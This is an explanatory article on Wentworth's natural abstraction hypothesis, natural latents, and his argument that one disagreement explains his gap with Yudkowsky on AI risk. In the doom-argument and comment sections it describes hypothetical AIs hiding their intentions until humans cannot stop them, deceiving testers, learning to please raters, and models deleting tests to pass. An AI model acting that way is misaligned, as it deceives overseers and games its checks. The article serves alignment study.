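# Will AI share human concepts? John Wentworth's one disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky

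## What are natural abstractions, and what had each man said about them before 2024?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. John Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky both work in it and consider the problem unsolved, but Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. On 10 June 2024, Wentworth offered an explanation of this gap in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's debate takes place. He traced most of the known differences between their views to one disagreement, about whether the concepts inside a powerful AI will match human ones. Wentworth expects that they mostly will. This expectation is called the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he had been working on it for years before the post.

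Wentworth is an independent researcher who tries to describe abstraction mathematically, often with David Lorell. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades. He and Nate Soares wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Wentworth came to the subject partly from biology. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on the alignment research podcast AXRP, he gives the example of the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar. It keeps going while the sugar concentration rises, and when it falls, the bacterium stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this as gathering information and making decisions, but their equations contain only chemical reactions. Wentworth knew of no way to get from those reactions to the "model of the world" in the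 biologists' description. Neural networks pose the same difficulty, since anyone can print out the numbers inside one but can't tell from them what the network represents.

In this debate, an ontology is the set of concepts a mind uses to represent the world. Most human concepts are abstractions, summaries that keep some information about a thing and drop the rest. *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023), a review of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to track the cat's position and direction of movement, because their effects reach it. It can ignore the motion of each hair on the cat, because effects that small become negligible before they reach it.

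### The hypothesis and the ideal gas

A natural abstraction is a summary that many different minds would arrive at because of how the world is built. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) split the hypothesis into three claims. "Abstractability" means that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself can hold all the information that matters far away from it. "Human-compatibility" means that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. "Convergence" means that a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same summaries. Wentworth treated the first two as empirical claims and hoped to prove much of the third.

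The standard illustration is a box of gas, which Wentworth (2025) works through in *The Plan*. Each collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities, and every real observer has some uncertainty. Suppose each collision multiplies the error by ten. An observer who knows a velocity to twenty decimal places then knows nothing useful about it after twenty collisions, and a molecule of air goes through billions of collisions a second. Better instruments would let the observer track the velocity for only a few more collisions.

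The collisions leave three quantities unchanged: the total energy, the number of particles and the volume of the box. After a short time, the best available prediction about the molecules is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, a standard statistical distribution that depends only on those three numbers. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all end up with the same summary, whatever the design of their minds, because the collisions have destroyed all the other information they could have used.

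Wentworth's evidence for abstractability beyond gases is the ordinary success of science. Billions of things could affect the speed of a sled on a slope, from the weather to the phase of the moon, yet controlling perhaps a dozen of them is enough to get a consistent speed. Trees are a harder case because no conservation law picks out "tree" the way one picks out energy in a gas. Wentworth (2020) argued in *Alignment By Default* that the concept is still natural. The positions of a tree's molecules and the exact pattern of its bark make no predictable difference to anything distant, so a mind predicting distant things can discard them and store much less information.

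That argument depends on the mind as well as the world. A simulation of every particle in a forest would predict the forest well without the concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed but replied that no real system will be able to run such a simulation any time soon. The case for "tree" is therefore somewhat weaker than the case for temperature, because chaos makes the discarded detail of a gas unavailable to any observer, while a large enough mind might use some of the discarded detail of a tree.

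### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell later gave the idea a mathematical form, the natural latent. A latent variable is a quantity, not directly observed, that a model uses to explain observations, as a doctor might explain several symptoms by one infection. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* introduces natural latents with an example of two pictures. Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob only the green ones, and Bob adds his own purple lines. The green lines are everything the two pictures have in common, and they include nothing found in only one picture.

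*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns "all" and "nothing else" into two conditions relating a latent variable, Λ, to two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂.

- **Mediation:** Λ accounts for all the dependence between the parts. For anyone who knows Λ, learning X₁ is no further help in predicting X₂. In symbols, P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ].
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to recover Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H is entropy, the uncertainty about Λ that remains, in bits, and ε is a small tolerance. When ε is zero, each part fixes Λ exactly.

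A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent, such as the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either of two separated regions, and once you know that reading, the molecules in one region provide essentially no information about those in the other.

A coin of unknown bias illustrates the conditions. Suppose someone flips it 1,000 times, and we call the first 500 flips X₁ and the last 500 X₂. If the first half contains 310 heads, we estimate the bias as 0.62, with a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500), or about 0.02. Someone who sees only the second half will get nearly the same estimate, so the bias is approximately redundant. The bias also mediates between the halves. If we don't know the bias, seeing 310 heads in the first half is a reason to expect about 310 in the second, but if we already know the bias is 0.62, the first half doesn't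 help us predict the second.

Other summaries of the same flips fail one condition or the other. The full record of the first half mediates trivially, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second half. The fact that heads came up more often than tails is easy to recover from either half unless the coin is nearly fair. But it doesn't mediate, because even when we know it, 480 heads in the first half is evidence of far more than 260 in the second. The bias contains enough information to explain the link between the halves and little that is peculiar to one of them.

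Natural latents do not always exist. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier account of the theory, notes that two single flips of a biased coin have no natural latent, not even an approximate one, because one flip gives too little information about the bias. For a natural latent to exist, each part must contain enough data to identify whatever connects the parts.

### What the theorem guarantees

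The central result of the 2025 paper concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same surroundings. Their latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ, may look nothing alike. The result is about when Alice can be sure that someone who knows the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on how to divide the observations into X₁ and X₂ and make the same predictions about those observations. They also assume that each agent's latent mediates between the two parts, which means it explains all of the dependence between them. Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee for every latent Bob might use if and only if her own latent is natural.

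The proof starts from the fact that Bob's latent mediates, so all the information that X₁ and X₂ share must pass through it. If Alice's latent is recoverable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, then it consists of shared information, and Bob's latent must contain it. For the converse, suppose Alice's latent is a function of any mediating latent Bob might choose. Bob could choose the raw data X₁, which trivially mediates, so X₁ must determine Alice's latent. He could also choose X₂, so X₂ must determine it too, and this is the redundancy condition. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent is a function of the other, so the two carry the same information.

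The result still holds approximately when the two conditions are only approximately met. If Bob's latent mediates with error ε_med and Alice's is redundant with error ε_red, then someone who knows Bob's latent has at most ε_med + 2ε_red of uncertainty left about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell compute a case with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Alice's variable is the majority result of a batch, and Bob's is the bias. The bias mediates exactly, so ε_med is zero, and ε_red is about 0.058 bits. Someone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the majority result, compared with a full bit for someone with no information.

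The assumption that the agents agree on predictions is the demanding one, since an AI worth worrying about would predict many things better than people do. In replies to comments on the forum version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the theorem can fail when the agents agree only approximately, although a variant of it avoids the problem. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the translation from Bob's variable to Alice's can be.

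In the coin example, 500 flips cannot determine the bias exactly, so redundancy in the strict sense holds only for a rounded bias, and the more coarsely one rounds, the worse the rounded figure mediates. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "stochastic" if it meets a looser condition: either part gives about as much information about it as both together, even if some uncertainty remains. In August 2025 they announced a proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a strict one of comparable quality exists too. The proof had a flaw they could not repair. A year later Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, published a new proof, written with the help of language models and checked by the proof assistant Lean. It shows that the strict latent's total error is at most 1,771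 times that of the stochastic one, and further work soon reduced the factor to 96. With that factor, a total error of a hundredth of a bit could still grow to almost a whole bit, so for now the result matters more in principle than in practice. Numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is near 2.

### How sure Wentworth was, and what depended on it

This leaves open whether the things people care about are natural abstractions. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He reasoned that "human" is a natural abstraction just as "tree" is, and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns, so a good summary of humans should include their values.

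In 2021 Wentworth restated the claim more cautiously. He said his 70% estimate had been for the natural abstraction hypothesis together with the proposition that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, and he raised it to at least 85%. The inputs are the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He was less certain that "human values" is itself a natural abstraction, chiefly because values can differ so much between distant cultures. The 2020 text had made a stronger claim, about values themselves, so the rise from 70% to at least 85% does not measure growing confidence in a single proposition.

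Wentworth also did not take a high probability here to mean that AI would turn out safe. In the same 2020 post, he gave only about a 10% chance that ordinary training would produce an aligned AI in the short term. A system can contain an excellent model of what people value and still pursue something else, so somebody has to find that model inside the system and make the system act on it.

Wentworth's research plan is an attempt to do this deliberately. According to *The Plan*, researchers would first understand abstraction and agency well enough to make interpretability (the study of what a neural network's internal workings represent) reliable. They would then look through an AI's concepts for a good target and "retarget the search". Wentworth had proposed this last step in August 2022, assuming that a capable AI contains a general planning process that can look for ways to reach many different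 goals. Researchers would locate that process and aim it at the concept they had chosen.

The plan depends on the hypothesis at nearly every stage. If an AI's concepts correspond to nothing in human thought, better interpretability tools will uncover structures that no one can name, and the search for a target will fail. If the concepts do correspond, researchers can even begin without an AI, because gases and electronic circuits should exhibit the same abstractions that a network will learn from them. The plan does not require the target to be "human values", which helps because Wentworth has doubts about that concept. By the end of 2025, Wentworth was calling natural latents a foothold and listing what they leave out. They show which information a good summary must carry, but little about how a mind would represent it or what laws connect one summary to another.

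### Lethality 33

Yudkowsky's best-known statement on the subject, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), points the other way. *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect that the first AI systems far more capable than humans will kill everyone. In item 33, Yudkowsky writes that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". His example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He writes that nobody knows what GPT-3 is thinking, partly because its matrices are unreadable and partly because what lies behind them is very likely so alien that it would not translate well into human thought even if people could see it.

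The second part of that is the problem for Wentworth's plan, because interpretability research might one day make the matrices readable but could not supply human concepts that the network had never formed. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that he is not calling its problems impossible in principle, and that people might solve them with a hundred years and unlimited attempts. But item 33 is a few sentences of assertion. It offers no argument about gases or trees to counter Wentworth's, and it does not distinguish an AI's concept of an electron from its concept of kindness. Wentworth quoted it in June 2024 as the most succinct evidence that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis.

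## How does one changed belief lead Wentworth to near-certain doom?

Wentworth is looking for what he calls a "delta", a small, local difference between two people's pictures of the world that accounts for most of the differences between their beliefs. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he treats each person's picture of the world as a computer program. Learning that today is cloudy sets the program's weather variable to "cloudy", and the program works out what follows. Suppose two people run identical programs except for one parameter, which is 5 in one and 0.3 in the other. Many later calculations may use that parameter, so the two people can disagree about a great deal.

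He also describes it using the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In those models, the operation do(X = x) sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and the change carries through to whatever the variable affects. A delta is one or a few such operations that make one person's model roughly match another's. Because the operation overrides a variable's causes, a delta can show where two people disagree without explaining why either of them believes what they do.

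People on LessWrong more often look for a crux, which LessWrong's *Double-Crux* defines as a fact that would change a person's conclusion in a disagreement if they changed their mind about it. Two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming may find that their disagreement depends entirely on whether there are crocodiles in the water. A delta is supposed to explain a whole pattern of differing beliefs, whereas a crux settles one conclusion. Wentworth's companion post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traces his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to how easy it is to verify solutions to problems. Wentworth gives Christiano's view on this almost no chance of being right.

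To approximate Yudkowsky's view, Wentworth takes his own model, switches natural abstraction from "mostly works" to "mostly fails", and follows the consequences. As far as he can tell, the result is basically Yudkowsky's view. He warns that he is not trying to pass Yudkowsky's "Intellectual Turing Test", which would mean stating the view so well that its holders would think he shared it. The argument is Wentworth's own reasoning, in his own terms, from a premise he thinks is probably false, and it leaves open whether Yudkowsky accepts that premise.

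### The argument step by step

Wentworth predicts that people will build superhuman AI agents that pursue goals, since many researchers openly say they are trying to. These agents would be so much more powerful than humans that humans would have practically no bargaining power. People's survival would then depend on how well the agents' goals match human interests.

He next assumes that natural abstraction fails so badly that human concepts have no faithful and robust translation into the AI's ontology, meaning one that keeps a concept's meaning in new situations and under strong optimization. For instance, any adequate translation might be too long to fit inside the system.

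The usual proposals for making AI safe then fail. Developers can't give an AI human values if it has no way to represent them. Telling it to follow instructions, or to do what its users mean, doesn't help either, because the instructions consist of human concepts too. Corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and help its makers fix its errors, runs into the same problem unless the concept is so natural that it translates even into a very alien ontology. Wentworth counts that possibility among Yudkowsky's hopes.

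Even an AI with the lasting goal of keeping humans around would be dangerous, because it would protect whatever fitted its own concept of "human". It might replace people with something that fitted equally well and used fewer resources. One commenter doubted that this had to be a catastrophe, arguing that a human mind running on a computer would be very unlike a biological human yet still human in the ways that matter. An alien concept of "human", in the commenter's view, might also pick out beings worth caring about. This is possible, but Wentworth's premise gives no reason to expect it.

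Interpretability research would find only rough correlations between an AI's internals and human concepts, and these would break down in new situations. In another commenter's analogy, a modern person travels back to the pharaoh Khufu's Egypt and has to forecast the harvest. The traveller might be executed for talking about plant viruses and chaos theory, and so says that the sun god Ra will provide. If Khufu could read the traveller's brain, he would find the neurons for "Ra" active, just as he expected, and would wrongly conclude that they saw the world the same way.

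A bad translation between an AI's concepts and ours can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose an AI's concept of "human" matches ours for everyone alive today. The difference won't show as long as the AI changes little in the world. But a powerful optimizer searches a huge range of possible arrangements for the ones that score highest by its own standard. Those are likely to include things nobody has ever seen, which may fit one concept of "human" but not the other. In Wentworth's story, humanity dies as soon as one of these agents optimizes hard enough for the translation to fail. Progress in AI doesn't help, because he supposes that ontologies become more alien as AIs become more powerful.

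The AIs would also be smart enough to foresee this. An AI that expects its goals to diverge from its makers' has a reason to hide its intentions until humans can no longer stop it. Good behaviour during testing would then be weak evidence of safety.

One commenter thought the assumption about bargaining power might still leave humans a way to survive. If there are many AIs with mutually alien ontologies, none of them can be sure of staying the most powerful, so all of them might want rules that protect every individual. They would then have a reason to keep the concepts in those rules translatable, and humans could be safe if the rules covered them too. That last condition is hard to meet, because AIs might protect one another out of mutual fear, but by Wentworth's assumption they would have almost nothing to fear from humans.

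### If the translation exists but is long

Wentworth says the argument oversimplifies mostly by assuming that no translation exists. If natural abstraction failed, he would expect a translation to exist but to be long in the AI's internal language, so people would need very high precision to instil it. He leaves the details for another discussion.

The longer a translation is, the more likely it is to contain an error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers get each element of a translation right 99% of the time, the errors are independent, and a single error ruins the whole translation. A translation with 10 elements would then succeed about 90% of the time, and one with 1,000 elements about 0.004% of the time. To raise the longer translation's success rate to 90%, developers would have to cut the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 10,000. The true odds would be better if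 a translation could survive a few errors, or if getting one element right made the others easier.

The later theorem by Wentworth and Lorell does not rule out this version of the problem, because it sets no limit on how complicated a translation can be. If natural abstraction works, Wentworth expects most human concepts to have translations that are faithful, robust and not especially long, and all the failed proposals become worth trying again.

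### What the probabilities add up to

If natural abstraction basically fails, Wentworth considers a 99% probability of doom "entirely reasonable and justified". He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10–20%, so this possibility adds only about 10 to 20 percentage points to his total estimate of the risk.

Wentworth's overall estimate of doom also depends on how dangerous AI is if natural abstraction holds, and the post gives neither figure. If the danger in that case were 10%, his overall estimate would be roughly 19–28%. If it were 50%, the estimate would be roughly 55–60%. The 10% and 50% are arbitrary, but they show how little we can infer about his overall pessimism from the 99% figure alone.

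When a commenter asked why he wasn't very optimistic, Wentworth pointed to the second half of *Alignment By Default* as his best written answer. It supposes that an AI has already formed a simple representation of human values, and that developers then train it on data about what people want. Any such data is only a proxy for what people value. If it records which answers human raters liked, for example, "what the raters like" will fit the data better than "what people value", and an AI that notices this will learn to please the raters. Training succeeds only if the data is good enough to steer the AI towards its model of human values but too noisy for the AI to work out how people collected it.

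Wentworth thought this window might not exist, and he put the chance of success at 10–20% even if the AI started with the right representation. He most expected failure through deception, because developers who keep AIs that seem to behave well will also keep some that only look aligned. These odds are for ordinary training, and he was more hopeful about deliberate research. The original version of *The Plan*, which predates the June 2024 post, gave his own programme better than even odds of working in time.

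### Could an AI predict people without using their concepts?

The main objection in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* was that an AI capable of defeating humanity would surely understand humans. The commenter argued that language models can already reason about people to some extent, and that a superhuman AI should be able to map human concepts onto its own. The AI might still not want to act on those concepts, but that did not seem to be a problem of ontology.

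Wentworth replied with a toy AI that models the whole world directly in quantum fields, the basic entities of modern particle physics. Its model contains simulations of people, so in some sense it contains their concepts too, but it never uses them in its reasoning. To give this AI a human goal, someone would have to specify the entire goal in terms of quantum fields. Wentworth doesn't expect real AIs to work like this. He meant the example to show that an AI could be highly capable, and could deal successfully with people, without using human concepts.

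The commenter thought such an AI would switch to human concepts when it needed them, as a physicist can solve a school mechanics problem without thinking about relativity. Wentworth said his own median expectation was the same, but he played devil's advocate and asked why the AI would bother. To hold a conversation, it could simulate the consequences of each sound it could play through its speaker, then choose the sound with the best results. To pass an exam, it could predict what the grader would mark as correct without considering what the questions mean.

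The commenter asked why it matters that the AI lacks human concepts if it can do everything it could have done with them. For example, people could ask it to optimize a company in a way they would accept after long deliberation. Wentworth answered that the AI represents this goal in its own ontology. He said it succeeds at its own version of the goal, and its versions of "company" and "accept" may be very different from ours in situations unlike those in its training. The commenter thought the AI could settle any doubtful case by predicting what a human would say if asked.

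A further reply in the thread explained how this could go wrong, using an example in which developers reward an AI whenever its output matches a wise philosopher's judgments. They hope it will learn what the philosopher believes. But a philosopher is not a basic object in an ontology of quantum fields, and other things match the judgments just as well, such as the sound waves in one part of the room or the transistors in the computer that stores the philosopher's works. An AI that tracks any of these earns full reward. If the philosopher later leaves the room, or someone reuses the computer's memory, the AI still consults the same air or transistors, which no longer hold anything resembling moral philosophy. The AI still maximizes something, but there is little reason to think the philosopher would approve of the result.

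Ordinary testing might miss the problem. Developers usually hold back some of their data for testing, but in this example the philosopher was present for all of it. The harder cases arise after deployment, when the AI acts with nobody there to judge. The AI's answer to "Would a human approve?" then depends entirely on how it represents a hypothetical person, because there is no real judgment to check it against. An alien ontology could make the most difference in these cases.

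### Objections to the quantum-field AI

One commenter noticed that the example fits badly with the premise of the doom argument. If the AI routinely simulates people, a translation of human concepts must fit inside it, and the AI could settle moral dilemmas by simulating somebody's favourite philosopher. This is a good objection to the extreme premise that no translation exists, but someone would still have to pick the philosopher out of the quantum fields. A simulation also wouldn't directly reveal a person's values. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says that even a quantum-level simulation of himself would not enable him to specify which fridge best serves his long-term values, because those values are not the same thing as his stated values or his choices.

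Another commenter argued that an AI might predict a person perfectly and still not know what that person wants. A thermostat could "want" its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at the set temperature, and its ordinary behaviour fits all three. Humans might look equally ambiguous to a superintelligence. Someone who drives to work may value survival above all but misjudge the risk, or may care enough about other things to accept it. The reply was that people, unlike thermostats, have goals that apply to imagined situations, so there is a fact about what they want even if behaviour alone does not reveal it. An AI could also use evidence from human evolution and the brain.

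A more practical objection was that language models learn by predicting enormous amounts of human text. Even a model that represented the world as quantum fields would constantly have to turn its simulations into words, so training would strongly reward a good translation layer between its ontology and English. The commenter also expected the simplest solution to be an ontology close to an English speaker's. Both points make the toy AI an unrealistic example of what training would produce, although a translation layer that works on existing text could still fail where no human text exists to check it.

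The same commenter then argued that the real problem was off-distribution generalization, whatever concepts the AI used. The philosopher example depends on an AI that knows where its training data is physically located, which the commenter called "accidental omniscience". An AI could have or lack that knowledge whether its concepts were human or alien. The defender of the example answered that concepts still affect which lessons an AI is likely to learn. An AI that already thinks in terms of beliefs can easily learn "say what the philosopher believes", while one that thinks only in fields has no such simple rule to learn. On this account, alien concepts are one of several causes of bad generalization.

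Another commenter proposed skipping natural abstraction and directly estimating how likely AIs are to generalize in catastrophic ways. They saw no reason in AI behaviour so far to expect such generalization. But the dispute is about situations unlike any that AIs have yet faced, so past behaviour can't settle it without some theory of what will carry over. Natural abstraction is one attempt at such a theory.

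Several commenters questioned the end of Wentworth's story, in which the AI deceives people, because an AI without human concepts should be poor at manipulation. It might try to win over a human gatekeeper with arguments too complex for any human to follow. One commenter added that it couldn't learn from human science either. It would have to rediscover physics through experiments, which take time no matter how fast it thinks, and people might have decades to unplug it. But an AI that could read our science could probably understand our values too.

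The quantum-field AI escapes this difficulty because it can simulate a listener's reaction to every possible sentence. No AI that people could build has that capacity, so a real one would need a compressed model of human beings. A model good enough to deceive people would probably include something close to their concepts of belief and trust. The extreme version of the argument therefore needs an AI that can fool people even though it is too alien to represent what they mean. The version with a long translation avoids much of this tension, since an AI could predict people well while developers still lacked the precision to build human concepts into its goal.

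### Understanding people without sharing their goals

One commenter who rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis still expects powerful AIs to understand humans very well. The commenter compares such an AI to an adult listening to a four-year-old who divides the world into Good people and Evil people. The child thinks the government does bad things because it has Evil people in it, and that the solution is to replace them with Good ones. The adult can follow this reasoning and predict what the child will say next, but would never use it to reform a government.

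The commenter therefore separated the ability to predict how humans would judge an outcome from the goal of bringing about outcomes they would judge well. An AI will acquire the ability anyway, because it improves prediction and helps with manipulating people. Developers have to supply the goal, and they may have no way to change the AI's goals, just as the commenter's neighbour would be happy to receive $10,000 but can't make the commenter want to hand it over. Or developers may be able to change the AI but not know what a change will do, just as full access to a language model's weights isn't enough to know how to make the model helpful.

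This answers the objection that a smart AI will know what we mean, because an AI could know this and still not act on it. It is weaker as an argument that natural abstraction makes the difference, since an AI that shared every human concept could also ignore our wishes. Still, the commenter thought that if the hypothesis were true, simple methods such as training on human feedback and then increasing the AI's intelligence might work. The commenter also acknowledged two missing steps in the argument that leads from alien concepts to a future without value.

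The commenter rejected the hypothesis because they thought very powerful AIs would probably converge on similar models of the world that differ from the human one. On this view, making far better predictions than people do requires a different ontology. In the terms Wentworth used in 2021, the commenter accepts something like "convergence" but denies "human-compatibility", so finding that AIs resemble one another would not show that they resemble us. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't settle this, because it assumes that the two agents make the same predictions. The ideal gas is a better reply, since even a far better predictor would still use its temperature. The commenter's position holds only if most of the concepts people care about are less like temperature and more like the child's Good and Evil, which better predictors stop using.

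## Did Yudkowsky agree that this was the disagreement?

Yudkowsky agreed only in part. Replying to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* the next day, he said he expected some noticeable overlap between an AI's ontology and ours for concepts that serve only to predict the natural world. It wouldn't surprise him, for example, to find that an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap for concepts to do with affordances, meaning what an agent can do with the things around it, and the least for concepts that mix in facts about the AI's own internals. He also doubted that developers can aim an AI at any goal they choose, and he guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about this than about shared concepts.

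He gave no example of an affordance, but one is that a person can grip a handle. An AI that acts through network connections or factory machinery might have little use for the concept of a handle and might group objects by properties that people never notice. A commenter similarly said that an advanced AI would have completely different sensors and actuators from ours.

### Reflective concepts

Yudkowsky's main example is "easy to understand". Unlike its length or vocabulary, how easy a textbook is to understand depends on the reader. Yudkowsky thinks an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort, and so might lack the concept altogether. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them, or into those it can predict and those it can't. But he also said that "easy to understand" might be general enough that the AI would have a counterpart.

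A concept is reflective in this sense if its boundary depends on the thinker's internals. Yudkowsky says most people don't notice when a definition depends on internals in this way, because they project the boundary onto the environment. When someone in the thread asked for examples, a reply listed "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective.

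A commenter objected to "marriage", noting that after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say the couple were never married, while the commenter would say they were. Marriage is a mixed case. People differ in which rules they give weight to, but the rules themselves are written down in church and civil law, where an AI could read them.

Yudkowsky considers corrigibility and human values both heavily reflective. If he is right, an AI could share all our physics concepts and still lack the ones needed for alignment. One commenter doubted that values are heavily reflective, since we can describe what an animal species values by watching it. The reply was that much of what people want concerns their own inner states, such as being happy or free of pain, and that people also want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that minimizes the amount of blue stuff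 in the universe has to consider itself only to the extent that it is blue.

That reply shows that human values are partly about human internals, but not that only a mind with similar internals could represent them. As another commenter pointed out, a person could probably learn to predict what intelligent aliens value and find easy to understand, without using the mental machinery people use to reflect on themselves. Humans are part of an AI's environment, so what is easy for a human is, for the AI, a fact about that environment.

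A further comment turned this into a positive argument. An AI that predicts anything closely tied to human behaviour has to model what goes on inside people, and treating them as pursuing goals takes little computation. The commenter therefore expected human values to appear in the AI as fairly explicit variables. The commenter also expected, with less confidence, that the AI would represent how people's values would develop if they thought more, much as one can partly foresee what a young cousin will come to care about.

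Someone objected that what people pursue often differs from what they call their values. The commenter answered that a good predictor would represent both. Knowing the correct answer to a maths problem helps to predict students' mistakes, and knowing what people are trying to express helps to predict how they will misdescribe their values. The objector accepted this but doubted that there is a correct answer about values, because neither people's stated wishes nor their considered ones form a coherent framework that extends far beyond ordinary human circumstances.

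The argument from prediction makes it likely that a capable AI will have some representation of human values. It gives less evidence of how good that representation will be in unfamiliar situations. The commenter who made the argument also saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to be related to ours in a way we would like. Researchers would benefit because they could look for the representation and use it as a starting point.

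Another commenter asked whether two random humans would be dangerous to each other for the same reason, given a large enough difference in power. After all, no two people mean exactly the same thing by "be helpful". The answer was that human brains share roughly the same architecture, so people usually differ only a little. The commenter then asked how much difference is too much, and nobody gave a threshold.

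### Can developers point an AI at a goal?

Yudkowsky separately doubts whether machine learning can robustly point an AI in any direction its builders intend, and this doubt would remain even if every human concept had a short translation into the AI's ontology. Training rewards or penalizes what a system does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. In item 19 of *AGI Ruin*, he says more specifically that there is no known way to make a system care about particular things in the world, as opposed to its own sense data and rewards.

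Commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* were still arguing about this item two years after Yudkowsky's reply. One said we have no good reason to think that any publicly known method of training language models instils preferences about the world itself, let alone about things we choose. Another pointed out that current models delete tests to get a passing result less often than earlier models did, which suggests that developers can shift a model's preferences from appearing to succeed towards actually succeeding. The reply was that nobody knows what preferences current models have or has a reliable way to steer them. The second commenter agreed with both points but still denied that caring about the world poses an extra theoretical difficulty, citing Wentworth's natural abstraction research as a reason.

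In his first answer to Yudkowsky, Wentworth doubted that this accounted for much of their disagreement, because he doesn't expect this kind of training to point an AI robustly at anything either. He thought pointing was more likely to explain how both of them differ from optimists such as the researcher Quintin Pope. Asked what he was hopeful about, he said he had no one specific thing in mind, because nobody yet knows what the next kind of AI will look like. His median guess was that the systems that "take off" are about one advance away, on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He named retargeting the search as an example of a technique he might rely on.

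So the two men agree that ordinary training is inadequate, but Wentworth thinks something else might work. One commenter who tried to reconstruct Yudkowsky's view was sceptical of Wentworth's example. The commenter expected that an AI would, by default, be a mess of patched-together optimization patterns, with no general search process to retarget. Natural abstractions wouldn't solve that problem, because researchers could find a good concept inside the AI and still have no search process to connect it to.

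### Wentworth's second answer

Wentworth returned to Yudkowsky's comment about a year and a half later, for LessWrong's review of posts from 2024. He thought an AI obviously wouldn't use "easy to understand" internally as a human does. But he thought "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for any mind that models humans, though he wasn't confident of this. He said the same could be true of many other reflective concepts. A doctor who has never had a migraine can still understand migraines well, but she uses that understanding to treat patients, not to decide whether to lie down. Wentworth thinks developers might be able to use such concepts for alignment, as long as they don't expect the AI to care about them automatically. He guessed that Yudkowsky would mostly agree.

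He also thought the question mattered less than it seemed. He would first want a strong AI to do hard science and engineering, such as running uploaded humans (human minds on computers), and this shouldn't require many reflective concepts. He usually doesn't imagine talking to the system in natural language. This narrows the task, but an AI doing engineering can still cause damage, and what counts as damage depends partly on what people care about. Corrigibility would help because people could stop and correct the AI without first specifying everything they value.

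Wentworth had come to suspect that corrigibility isn't reflective at all. Yudkowsky had earlier suggested that it might have a "compact core" that would be the same for aliens trying to build a corrigible AI. To find this core, an AI might imagine that it is prone to errors and is building another AI, then ask how it would want the second AI to behave. Wentworth agrees that this description is extremely reflective but argues that the behaviour it describes may not be. For example, "what you would order if you were me" is a reflective description, but it may refer to a bowl of soup. If researchers could describe the behaviour directly, they wouldn't need the reflective description. Wentworth had also argued earlier that corrigibility, if it works out, will be mathematically simple in a way that human values aren't, which should make it easier for researchers to check that they have found the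 right concept inside an AI.

### Corrigibility as a kind of goal

His candidate for the direct description comes from Wentworth and Lorell's *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025). A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. Suppose someone's only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake. They don't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if they first need to fetch cocoa powder, they can't smash the eggs or let the oven melt while doing so, because they will need both. The instrumental goal comes with unstated constraints against making the agent's other subgoals harder to achieve.

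A chef in a restaurant has more constraints. If he wants only the restaurant's long-term success, he doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so he avoids wasting any ingredient or breaking any tool that might be useful. Other chefs are working too, so he puts the eggs back where they will look, or tells them where the eggs are. His goal of baking a cake therefore makes him careful with shared resources and open about what he is doing. Wentworth and Lorell think this sounds a lot like corrigibility.

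Wentworth and Lorell then suggest leaving out the terminal goal. Many different goals require the same resources, such as clean plates, counter space and money in the restaurant. An agent that didn't interfere with these shared subgoals wouldn't obstruct most other agents, whatever those agents ultimately wanted. They propose an AI whose top-level goals are all of this kind. They hope its good behaviour would extend to situations the designers hadn't considered, because it would come from a single concept.

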